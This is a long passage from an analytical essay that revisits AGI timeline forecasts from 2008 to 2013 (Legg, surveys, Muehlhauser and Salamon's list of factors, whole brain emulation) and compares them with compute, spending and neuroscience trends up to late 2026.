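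The mode is the single most likely year. The mean is later because a log-normal curve has a long tail on the right, and a small chance of a very late date pulls the average up. The median, which has half the probability on each side, lies between them. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the waiting time, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

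Squaring the mean and multiplying by the mode cancels σ and leaves the cube of the median:

median = (mean² × mode)^(1/3)

Legg did not give a zero point for the curve. Counting from the start of 2010, the mean is 18 years and the mode 15, so the median is (18² × 15)^(1/3), or about 16.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026. Counting from 2012 moves this date by only a few days.

The same numbers give a σ of about 0.35, which determines the rest of the curve. It doesn't quite match either of the other versions of his forecast. (The table assumes that his 90% interval left 5% on each side.)

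| Version of Legg's forecast | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reported in December 2009 | 2018 | – | – | – | 2036 |
| Answer to Kruel | – | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | – |
| Log-normal curve, counted from 2010 | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 | 2036 | 2040 |

Legg's two forecasts have similar central dates but differ on how late human-level AI might arrive. His 2009 interval implied only a 5% chance of it arriving after 2036, but he told Kruel there was a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050. If human-level AI came in 2045, the answer to Kruel would look reasonable and the 2009 interval much too narrow.

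In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explained that he settled on these dates around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He became convinced that computing power and the quantity of data would grow exponentially for decades. This growth would reward anyone who found an algorithm that could use them, so he thought somebody probably would. He also estimated that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which developers were doing by 2023.

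This is a better argument than the bare claim that fast enough chips will produce AI, because it also gives a reason to expect the software. Its outline was more accurate than its details. Legg expected computers running at 10^18 FLOPS to be commonplace by 2020, but no computer on the public Top500 ranking reached that speed until 2022. He also guessed that within ten years techniques such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis would produce a generative model that could do the job of the brain's cortex. Generative models did become central to AI, but not through the techniques he listed. Al Fin objected at the time that human intelligence was not algorithmic and called the "algorithm mindset" a curse on the field. The abilities language models have gained since then are strong evidence against that objection.

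#### The proto-AGI forecast

At the end of 2011 Legg added an interim forecast, a practice Armstrong and Sotala would soon recommend. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language. It would learn nearly all of these skills instead of having them programmed in, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had separate learned systems for each of those skills, but no well-known system combined them. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could handle text, images, video games and a robot arm, but not sound. The forecast missed its deadline by a few years, but the part about learning was right.

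#### Still 50% by 2028

In December 2025, Legg still gave a 50% chance by 2028 and cited his 2009 blog post as proof of his consistency. He was speaking with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

Legg must have become more optimistic to keep the same number. The old curve placed about 44% of its probability before the start of 2026, and only about 19 of the remaining 56 percentage points before the end of 2028. Someone relying only on the curve would therefore have said 34%, not 50%. Legg had seen language models arrive in the meantime, and he told Patel in 2023 that he saw no big obstacles ahead.

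He also now distinguished between two kinds of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physical theories and great symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In his early posts he referred only to roughly human-level AGI. If that meant a typical person's abilities, his best guess is still 2028, but if it meant full AGI, his best guess has slipped to the early 2030s.

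### Whether today's systems qualify

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The AI must first match typical human performance on every one of perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks. A team then spends a month or more looking for any other mental task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may examine the AI's inner workings, and a single failure disqualifies the AI.

By this standard, Legg thought in December 2025 that current systems showed much more than "sparks" of AGI but still fell short. They could use far more languages than any person and had phenomenal general knowledge. But they were poor at learning a job over weeks or months, made mistakes about perspective in pictures, and miscounted the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He expected researchers to fix these problems within a few years, some with better data and others with new designs.

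Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and still runs it, has used a much harder standard. In January 2026 he said that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, citing Einstein and Picasso, and he added the physical skill of elite athletes. He said current systems were "nowhere near" that standard and put AGI five to ten years away. He has also proposed a test that almost every human would fail. The test, described in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

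Hassabis has since moved his dates much earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by May he was giving a date of around 2030, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. He attributed the change partly to progress with agents. He also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his dates are partly advocacy.

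The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, preferred Hassabis's January position. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepted the strict definition and concluded that AGI would not arrive this decade. By contrast, Hassabis's interviewer said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered AGI poorly defined and wished everyone could agree that the milestone had already passed.

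These people disagree more about which failures matter than about what the systems can do. A language model may solve a hard mathematical problem and then make an elementary logical error, and it does not automatically learn from its mistakes as an employee would. Someone who averages over all its abilities may well call it human-level, but someone who uses a test that allows no gaps, such as Legg's, will not.

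Even a system that passed might take a long time to change ordinary work. In March 2024, Legg said that practical deployment of AGI was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). His 2028 date therefore refers to what a computer will be able to do, and machines might not take over most professions by then.

### The old dates beside newer ones

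AI Impacts has continued to survey people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter condition than any used in the 2009–2013 surveys. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this were 2029, 2060 and 2288 in the 2022 survey, and 2027, 2047 and 2186 in the 2023 survey. In the year between the surveys, when ChatGPT came out, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier.

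The old medians of 2035 to 2050 don't look too late compared with that 2047, but they look six to twenty-two years late compared with Hassabis's 2028 or 2029. However, comparing AGI enthusiasts from 2009 with a broad sample of researchers from 2023, or an earlier broad sample with a company founder today, is misleading. Kruel's interviews allow a fairer comparison because they separate AGI researchers from other AI researchers. His AGI researchers had a median of 2031, which is close to what Legg and Hassabis say today, so the enthusiasts' dates have barely changed in fifteen years. His other AI researchers had a median of 2062. Their nearest modern counterparts said 2047, about fifteen years closer to the enthusiasts' dates, even though they were asked a stricter question.

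The agreement between these forecasts is encouraging for the enthusiasts, but the outcome is not yet known. Kruel's two groups had only 23 people in total, and the 2023 survey is three years old and had a 15% response rate. AI company leaders also have commercial reasons to say their product will soon be very powerful.

How well the old dates hold up in late 2026 depends mostly on the milestone each respondent was asked about. The AGI-09 group's 2040 date for passing a Turing test now seems much too late if five minutes of conversation is enough, since language models chat fluently. The date is harder to judge if the test is an hour with a determined expert, who could look for the gaps that Legg describes. Kruel's 2035 may also turn out to be late, because his question was about science and technical work and allowed uneven ability, which suits language models. Legg expected them to reach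 professional level and beyond in programming and mathematics while still weak elsewhere.

The Winter Intelligence group's date of 2050 is harder to fault, because "human-level" could mean anything from the ability of a typical person (Legg's standard) to that of Einstein (Hassabis's). The group gave a 10% chance by 2028, which looks too cautious for the typical person and reasonable for Einstein. On the strictest definitions, the forecasts with early dates and narrow ranges are most likely to prove wrong, especially Legg's 2009 interval, which left little probability for dates after 2036. Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years is the only one from the period that now looks far too late on almost any definition.

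## The 2012 list of what would speed up or slow down AI

Legg used the growth of computing power and data to predict a date for advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon considered similar trends in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* but declined to give a date. They listed what could speed up or slow down AI, without saying how much each factor would matter. They defined "AI" as systems at least as good as people in virtually every domain of interest.

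They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, or that better hardware would lead to better software. Nor did they assume that technology improves exponentially, since some trends follow an S-curve that levels off. Without these assumptions, trends in chip speed cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive.

Like Rayhawk and colleagues, they also avoided telling a detailed story, because each added step makes a story less likely. They looked for outcomes that many paths lead to, such as the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. Each extra path makes such an outcome more likely. If five independent paths each had a 20% chance of producing an outcome, it would happen about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The paths to AI are not independent, because cheaper chips help most of them and a global disaster would block them all, so the same five chances would give a lower total.

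Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that nobody should be 90% confident either that AI would arrive this century or that it wouldn't. They called this conclusion reasonable but not scientific.

### The eleven factors

| Factor | Effect on AI | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| An end to Moore's law | Slower | Chips may stop improving at their old pace. |
| Depletion of low-hanging fruit | Slower | In some sciences, each discovery takes more effort than the last. |
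| Societal collapse | Slower | A political, economic or natural disaster could stall research. |
| Disinclination | Slower | People may not want to create their own successors, and may stop others from doing so. |
| More hardware | Faster | Cheap computing speeds up existing methods and allows more experiments and larger datasets. |
| Better algorithms | Faster | A mathematical insight can greatly reduce the computing a task needs. |
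| Massive datasets | Faster | Huge collections of human transcripts and translations had already transformed two fields. |
| Psychology and neuroscience | Faster | Research on minds and brains had inspired useful AI methods and would inspire more. |
| Accelerated science | Faster | The world would have more scientists with better tools, and perhaps drugs to sharpen their thinking. |
| Economic incentive | Faster | As programs approach human ability, employers will want machines that cost less than workers. |
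| First-mover incentives | Faster | Once AI seems near, governments and companies will spend heavily to get it first. |

### Chips kept improving

Moore's law, in the loose sense of computing power per dollar, has not ended. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, found that computing power per dollar had doubled every 2.1 years on chips used for machine learning. Since 2023 it has doubled every 1.7 years, although Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a jump when Nvidia's Blackwell chips came out. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar, a slightly faster improvement than doubling every two years.

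Much of the longer-run gain came from specialisation. Raw operations per second rose by only about 20% a year, according to Epoch AI, doubling in just under four years. Chip designers added circuits called tensor cores for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, and let programs use shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* credits a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores with a further tenfold increase in speed. Programs that need high precision or do little matrix multiplication gain much less from these changes.

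Memory capacity and bandwidth have improved more slowly, doubling about every four years. Fast chips therefore spend more of their time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

### Most of the growth came from spending

The computing used to train the largest models has grown far faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or a little under fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

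Better chips can account for only part of this. The rest came from buying more of them and running them for longer. Because these factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

share due to better chips = log(growth due to better chips) ÷ log(total growth)

Several of Epoch's datasets allow the calculation.

| What grew | Total growth | Growth due to better chips | Their share |
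|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, compared with training cost, since 2020 | 5× a year | 1.4× a year | 22% |
| Training compute, split into its components, since 2018 | 3.6× a year | 1.41× a year | 27% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to end of 2025 | 40× in all | 2.5× in all | 25% |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, compared with its electrical power, since 2024 | 3.3× a year | 1.4× a year | 30% |

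In the first row, training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for increased computing per dollar. The second row uses Epoch AI's finding that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. This slightly overstates the contribution of better chips, because faster chips also cost more. In the third row, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch's data rose from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion. The fourth row measures computing per unit of electricity rather than per dollar.

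By all four methods, better chips account for between a fifth and a third of the growth in training compute. The first result depends heavily on the cost estimate. An older figure in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in training costs at only 2.4-fold a year, which, combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, would raise the share to about 46%. Still, if a quarter is roughly right, better chips alone would have increased training compute tenfold since 2020, instead of 10,000-fold.

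Nobody outside the companies can extend this record reliably through 2026. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes no 2026 models, and in September 2026 Epoch still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known. When a company publishes too little information, Epoch may infer the compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates, but they cover all of a company's chip use, including serving customers, so they don't reveal the size of any one training run.

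A lab can spend more on computing and still use less of it for a final training run. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of that money paid for experiments. Muehlhauser and Salamon had expected researchers to use cheap hardware this way, trying out many designs and keeping the ones that work.

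### Data centres and who pays for them

The largest machines have grown even faster in the last two years than before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. By November 2026 the record was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee.

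The money comes mainly from large technology companies and investors in the AI developers. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP early that year, twice its previous share.

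Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore made a good point about economic incentives, although the spending came earlier than their explanation implies. They expected demand to rise as machines became able to replace workers, but much of the investment depends on expectations about what later models will do. AI companies earned tens of billions of dollars in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), but single data centres were costing comparable sums. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. When Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office that November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

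Companies also spend because they fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. A press account from August 2026, reposted in *GPT 6*, describes an industry that measures its technical leads in weeks.

This growth may be hard to sustain. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world's total supply of AI computing is growing because other users still have most of it. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many new chips the world can make. Training runs also can't keep getting longer forever, and Epoch AI thinks an end to that trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027.

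### What the list had to say about text

"Massive datasets" is the item that comes closest to describing language models. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation had come from large collections of words that people had transcribed or translated, not from faster hardware or cleverer hand-written rules. But in their examples, people had produced the right answers for one task, and the resulting program did only that task. They did not discuss the possibility that a single program could learn to translate, write code and do arithmetic by reading ordinary writing with no answers marked.

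They expected datasets to grow because disk storage was getting cheaper. Storage turned out not to be the difficulty. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each would fit on a few ordinary hard disks. Processing that much text is the expensive part. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the network × tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (adjustable number) to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections, or six in total. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it needed 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate. For a model of the same size, doubling the amount of text also doubles the computing needed, so the dataset item depends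 on the hardware item.

More text doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements, another factor on the list. In 2024 Epoch estimated that progress in language-model algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months.

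### Brain research and faster science

The neuroscience item described past progress more accurately than it predicted later progress. Neural networks came from early ideas about the brain, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on behavioural psychology. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited both and reported that experts expected the borrowing to continue and perhaps speed up. There is less evidence that this happened. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, came from Google researchers working on machine translation in 2017, and developers have since improved it mainly through engineering and experiment.

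As Muehlhauser and Salamon expected, science has gained more researchers, especially in China. Their other suggestions included brain-computer interfaces and online collaboration between mathematicians. In 2026, AI was the fastest-spreading tool. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% saying it contributed substantially to the research. That autumn, OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at customer prices. These figures track how much scientists use AI, because how much it speeds up their work is harder to measure.

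### The brakes

Discoveries in AI may well be getting harder, but it is difficult to tell. Epoch combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. Researchers found this new method when the older one may have been producing smaller gains. A steady rise on the index doesn't show whether each improvement takes more effort than the last, because the inputs to AI research were growing several-fold a year and the index's units are arbitrary.

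AI could also take over part of the extra effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI could do AI research, the resulting feedback might outweigh diminishing returns. The argument depends on automation that was still incomplete in late 2026.

The next item, societal collapse, is untested because no such collapse has happened. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted work and supply chains around the world, but training compute kept growing throughout. Muehlhauser and Salamon meant a far worse disaster, one that would nearly halt science.

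Muehlhauser and Salamon reported that the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter both considered disinclination the most likely obstacle. Disinclination has so far caused delays of weeks or months. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model to wait for new safeguards, and by mid-November Epoch was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments have been more willing to slow a rival than to slow AI as a whole. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, where Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, which suggests that the incentives against slowing down are strong.

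### Can a list without weights be a forecast?

The list can't be scored as a forecast of when AI will arrive, because it doesn't make faster progress any more probable than a halt. A reader can point to hardware and incentives to explain why progress sped up, but could have pointed to the end of Moore's law and the shortage of easy discoveries if it had stopped in 2013. The only numbers Muehlhauser and Salamon attached to their conclusion were the two 90% limits, which can't be settled until AI arrives or the century ends.

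Each item can be checked because it gives a cause and the direction of its expected effect. Hardware, data, algorithms and both kinds of incentive have all affected AI progress in the direction Muehlhauser and Salamon expected. The list improves on The Uncertain Future, which had no question about data and included money only as a factor in copying brains. But the success is modest, since few people in 2012 would have denied that more money or better algorithms would help.

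It was hard to judge how much each item on the list would matter. Suppose two people in 2020 accepted every item and tried to predict how much training compute would grow by 2026. One attributed all the growth to cheaper chips and predicted a tenfold increase. The other also expected companies to increase their budgets a thousandfold, and so predicted a 10,000-fold increase. Both could have cited Muehlhauser and Salamon, though their forecasts differed by a factor of 1,000.

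A plain list also doesn't show how its items affect one another. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early successes with deep learning persuaded developers to build larger clusters. Better models then brought in revenue and investment, which paid for more chips and more experiments with algorithms. Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned some of these links, such as cheap computing making larger datasets usable, but they did not model how growth in one factor would increase growth in another. If they had given even a rough range for each growth rate and a rule for combining them, readers could have tested those estimates by 2020.

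## Would brain emulation arrive before other AI?

Cheaper chips and larger research budgets would help every route to human-level AI, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's list doesn't show which route would come first. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which the first human-level software is a whole brain emulation, a copy of somebody's brain. The new minds would start out with human memories and motives, and their owners could copy them like any other file.

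The technical basis for such scenarios was *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that followed FHI's workshop in May 2007. It listed the technologies an emulation would need and estimated when computers would be fast enough to run one.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. In the version they considered most practical, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimate from the pictures how each part behaves. A computer would then run a model of all the parts, connected to a simulated body.

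They used "emulation" in a strict sense. Suppose a system has a state x that changes according to a rule f, and produces an output O according to a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same input I. An emulation must also follow the same rule f, although it may represent the states differently. A clock app simulates a grandfather clock if it shows the same time. An emulation would need a pendulum and gears, and it would run slow if a user lengthened the pendulum.

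The main attraction of brain emulation was that nobody would have to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence. Researchers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, and intelligent behaviour should then emerge as it does in the original. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that researchers would still need some understanding to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

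They also had to assume what they called scale separation, which means that a model of the brain can leave out everything below a certain size. Someone who emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore its electrons, because small fluctuations in a current don't change a bit. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because tiny eddies can eventually alter the whole flow. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, whole brain emulation may be impossible in practice.

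### How much computing an emulation needs

The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) | Earliest year for $1 million, ordinary computers | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputers |
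|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

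The level 5 figure comes from multiplying 10^15 compartments by 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second. Each step down the table adds three or four orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knew.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Even at level 5, meeting that date required either a large budget or fast progress in supercomputers. A million dollars' worth of ordinary computers would not be powerful enough until 2068, while $1 billion' worth would be powerful enough by about 2049.

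These dates also apply only to the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the hardest technologies to forecast were those specific to emulation, such as reading a neuron's function from an image of it, because few researchers worked on them and there was little commercial demand.

The supercomputer column has already proved too optimistic. The forecast there was that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPS in 2019, but no machine on the Top500 list reached that speed until 2022, and that machine cost far more.

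### Who thought emulation would come first

Hanson is the clearest case of a forecaster who expected emulation to come first, but even he gave no probability for it in his 2008 scenario. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly advanced AI would take off. In Hanson's scenario, companies race to produce a sane and cooperative emulation, and then to make it cheap enough to sell. When commenters objected, he replied that the scenario "assumes whole-brain emulation without other forms of machine intelligence" and that its likelihood was a matter for other posts. He did say that his experience in AI research led him to expect that better designs for minds would be very hard to find once the easy gains were gone. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations come first and describes a whole society on that basis.

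Shulman replied in two posts and many comments. He took Hanson's scenario as given and argued about whether one emulation project could come to dominate the world, without estimating how likely the scenario was. But he doubted that emulations would be the only advanced AI for long. He asked Hanson to imagine researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million fast copies, and suggested that they could surely write a superhuman AI within a month. On this view, emulation might come first but soon lead to de novo AI.

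In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, and they did not claim that emulation would arrive first. They preferred to forecast emulation because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far away AI was. In 2010 Sandberg suggested speeding up emulation research if AI seemed to be stuck for lack of new ideas. Bostrom was still undecided in *Superintelligence*. He thought AI might plausibly succeed first but gave emulation some chance of being quicker. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the book, he expected the technologies for emulation by "very roughly" mid-century.

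Salamon helped build The Uncertain Future, where users entered separate dates for brain emulation and other AI, with no built-in assumption about which would come first. So neither the Singularity Institute nor FHI predicted that emulation would come first.

Outside the two institutes, the neuroscientist Randal Koene was a stronger advocate. In *Embracing competitive developments*, he called emulation the most conservative way to get minds that could run on something other than a brain. He also suggested that truly general superintelligent AI might be impossible, because a mind free to rewrite its own goals could conclude that nothing was worth doing. If so, emulation would arrive first by default, though his main interest was helping human minds survive.

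AI researchers were divided on whole brain emulation. In a survey, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and let respondents choose several. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of respondents from AGI conferences chose emulation, but none from the group of most-cited AI authors did. Because the question was about contributions rather than order of arrival, even those who chose emulation may not have expected it to come first.

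### Copying a brain and building an aeroplane

The argument that brain emulation would arrive before other AI started from the lack of a working theory of intelligence. Evolution had already produced intelligent brains, and the argument held that engineers could copy one without understanding how it worked. On this view, emulation needed better microscopes and faster computers, which engineers knew how to improve, while other AI needed insights that might never come.

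Hawkins, one of the experts quoted in The Uncertain Future, expected that using the brain's general principles would lead to AI sooner than copying the brain in detail. Others compared the problem to flight, since engineers built aeroplanes, which need neither feathers nor muscles, without first building an artificial bird.

Yudkowsky used the same comparison to make a narrower point. He could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird, but he thought that making emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper, as Hanson expected companies to do, would require enough understanding to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could save a great deal by leaving things out. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also expected early emulations to be more detailed than later ones.

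Both sides mostly assumed that anyone who didn't copy a brain would have to understand intelligence. Emulation was attractive because it seemed to avoid that requirement. Language models undermined the assumption by getting their skills from training, which gave de novo AI the same advantage, and the training data was already on the web. The people who compared AI to aeroplanes were right that de novo AI would lead, but it needed much less theory than many of them expected.

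### Would emulation first have been safer?

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that he thought emulations would be easier to make docile or friendly than other AI. An emulation would presumably start with the motives of a person others already knew. He also noted that emulation research might produce insights into thinking that would help people build other AI. He considered this relatively good news because he preferred AI to arrive early. Someone who wanted emulations to be well established before other AI existed would see it as a serious drawback.

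Yudkowsky was less reassured by human motives. He imagined many copies of apparently nice people slowly going insane in the same way, or resenting their exploitation. Shulman pointed out that a project could test copies exhaustively and regularly restore them from saved versions. This would make them more predictable and so safer for their owner, but it could also give a government a workforce whose loyalty never changed, which might be very dangerous to everyone else.

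An early emulation might also not be an accurate copy of the person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a personal memo from 2026 with many calculations done using an AI model, compares the effects of slightly wrong learning rules to those of long-term drug use. The emulation might be recognisably similar to the original person but learn differently and have a different personality. With no learning rules at all, it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A person's good character before the scan would then be weak evidence about the emulation's character.

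The same memo also estimates that each early emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips to run at normal human speed. At 20,000 each, the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents it projects for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, even if no other AI used any of them. The safety claim remains untested, but a small, slow group of imperfect copies would probably have offered less protection than Sandberg hoped.

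### What neuroscientists have achieved since 2008

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviewed progress since the roadmap. Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and several thousand by 2025. Microscopes that detect the glow of active neurons went from recording a few thousand cells to about a million in mice. The cost of mapping a neuron's connections fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

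| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete in 1986 | Simple movement, without learning |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete in 2024 | Some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex in 2025, with corrections continuing | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Small samples | Simplified networks with estimated wiring |

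The wiring map of the fly brain took five years to digitise and soon led to a working model. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave each of the 140,000 neurons a simple firing rule and connected them according to the map. When the researchers sent a sugar signal into the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model could not fly, court or learn. This work is strong evidence that a wiring map can explain particular circuits, but much weaker evidence that a whole emulated fly is close.

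The mouse project combined a map with recordings of activity from the same tissue, which makes the map more useful for building models. A cubic millimetre is about 1/500 of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. People still have to correct the software's tracing errors, and Schons reports that one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for about 1.4 million people.

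Neural networks have started to take over this job. Google's PATHFINDER, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, reduces the human work about 80-fold. Partly for this reason, Schons believes that a project could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. The roadmap expressed the hope that partial brain emulations would help AI, but so far AI has done a great deal to help brain mapping.

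### Why a wiring map is not an emulation

Biologists have had the worm's wiring map for forty years and still cannot emulate the worm. The map shows which neurons connect, but the same connections can do different things. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, which fires when its total input passes a threshold. If A and B each add 1 when active and the threshold is 1.5, C fires only when both are active. If the threshold is 0.5, C fires when either is active. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but B subtracts 1 instead, C fires only when A is active and B is not.

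To choose the right numbers for an emulation, researchers need to know what the neurons do in a living animal. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons, and less than a third if the animal can crawl freely, because its head swings so fast and its body twists into so many shapes that software loses track of the cells. The gap is much larger for bigger brains. Schons calculates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times the rate a microscope achieves when recording a million cells at 20 frames a second.

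Learning is even harder to model, because the rules must also describe how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over hours or weeks. Imaging every synapse destroys the tissue, so nobody can image the same brain this way before and after it learns something. Most models therefore keep their connections fixed. Most also omit hormones and other chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

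Of the three steps in the 2008 roadmap, interpretation has lagged furthest behind. Simulation has advanced far enough that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a crude model of a human brain, with 86 billion simple neurons, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had no detailed brain data to use in the model. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells.

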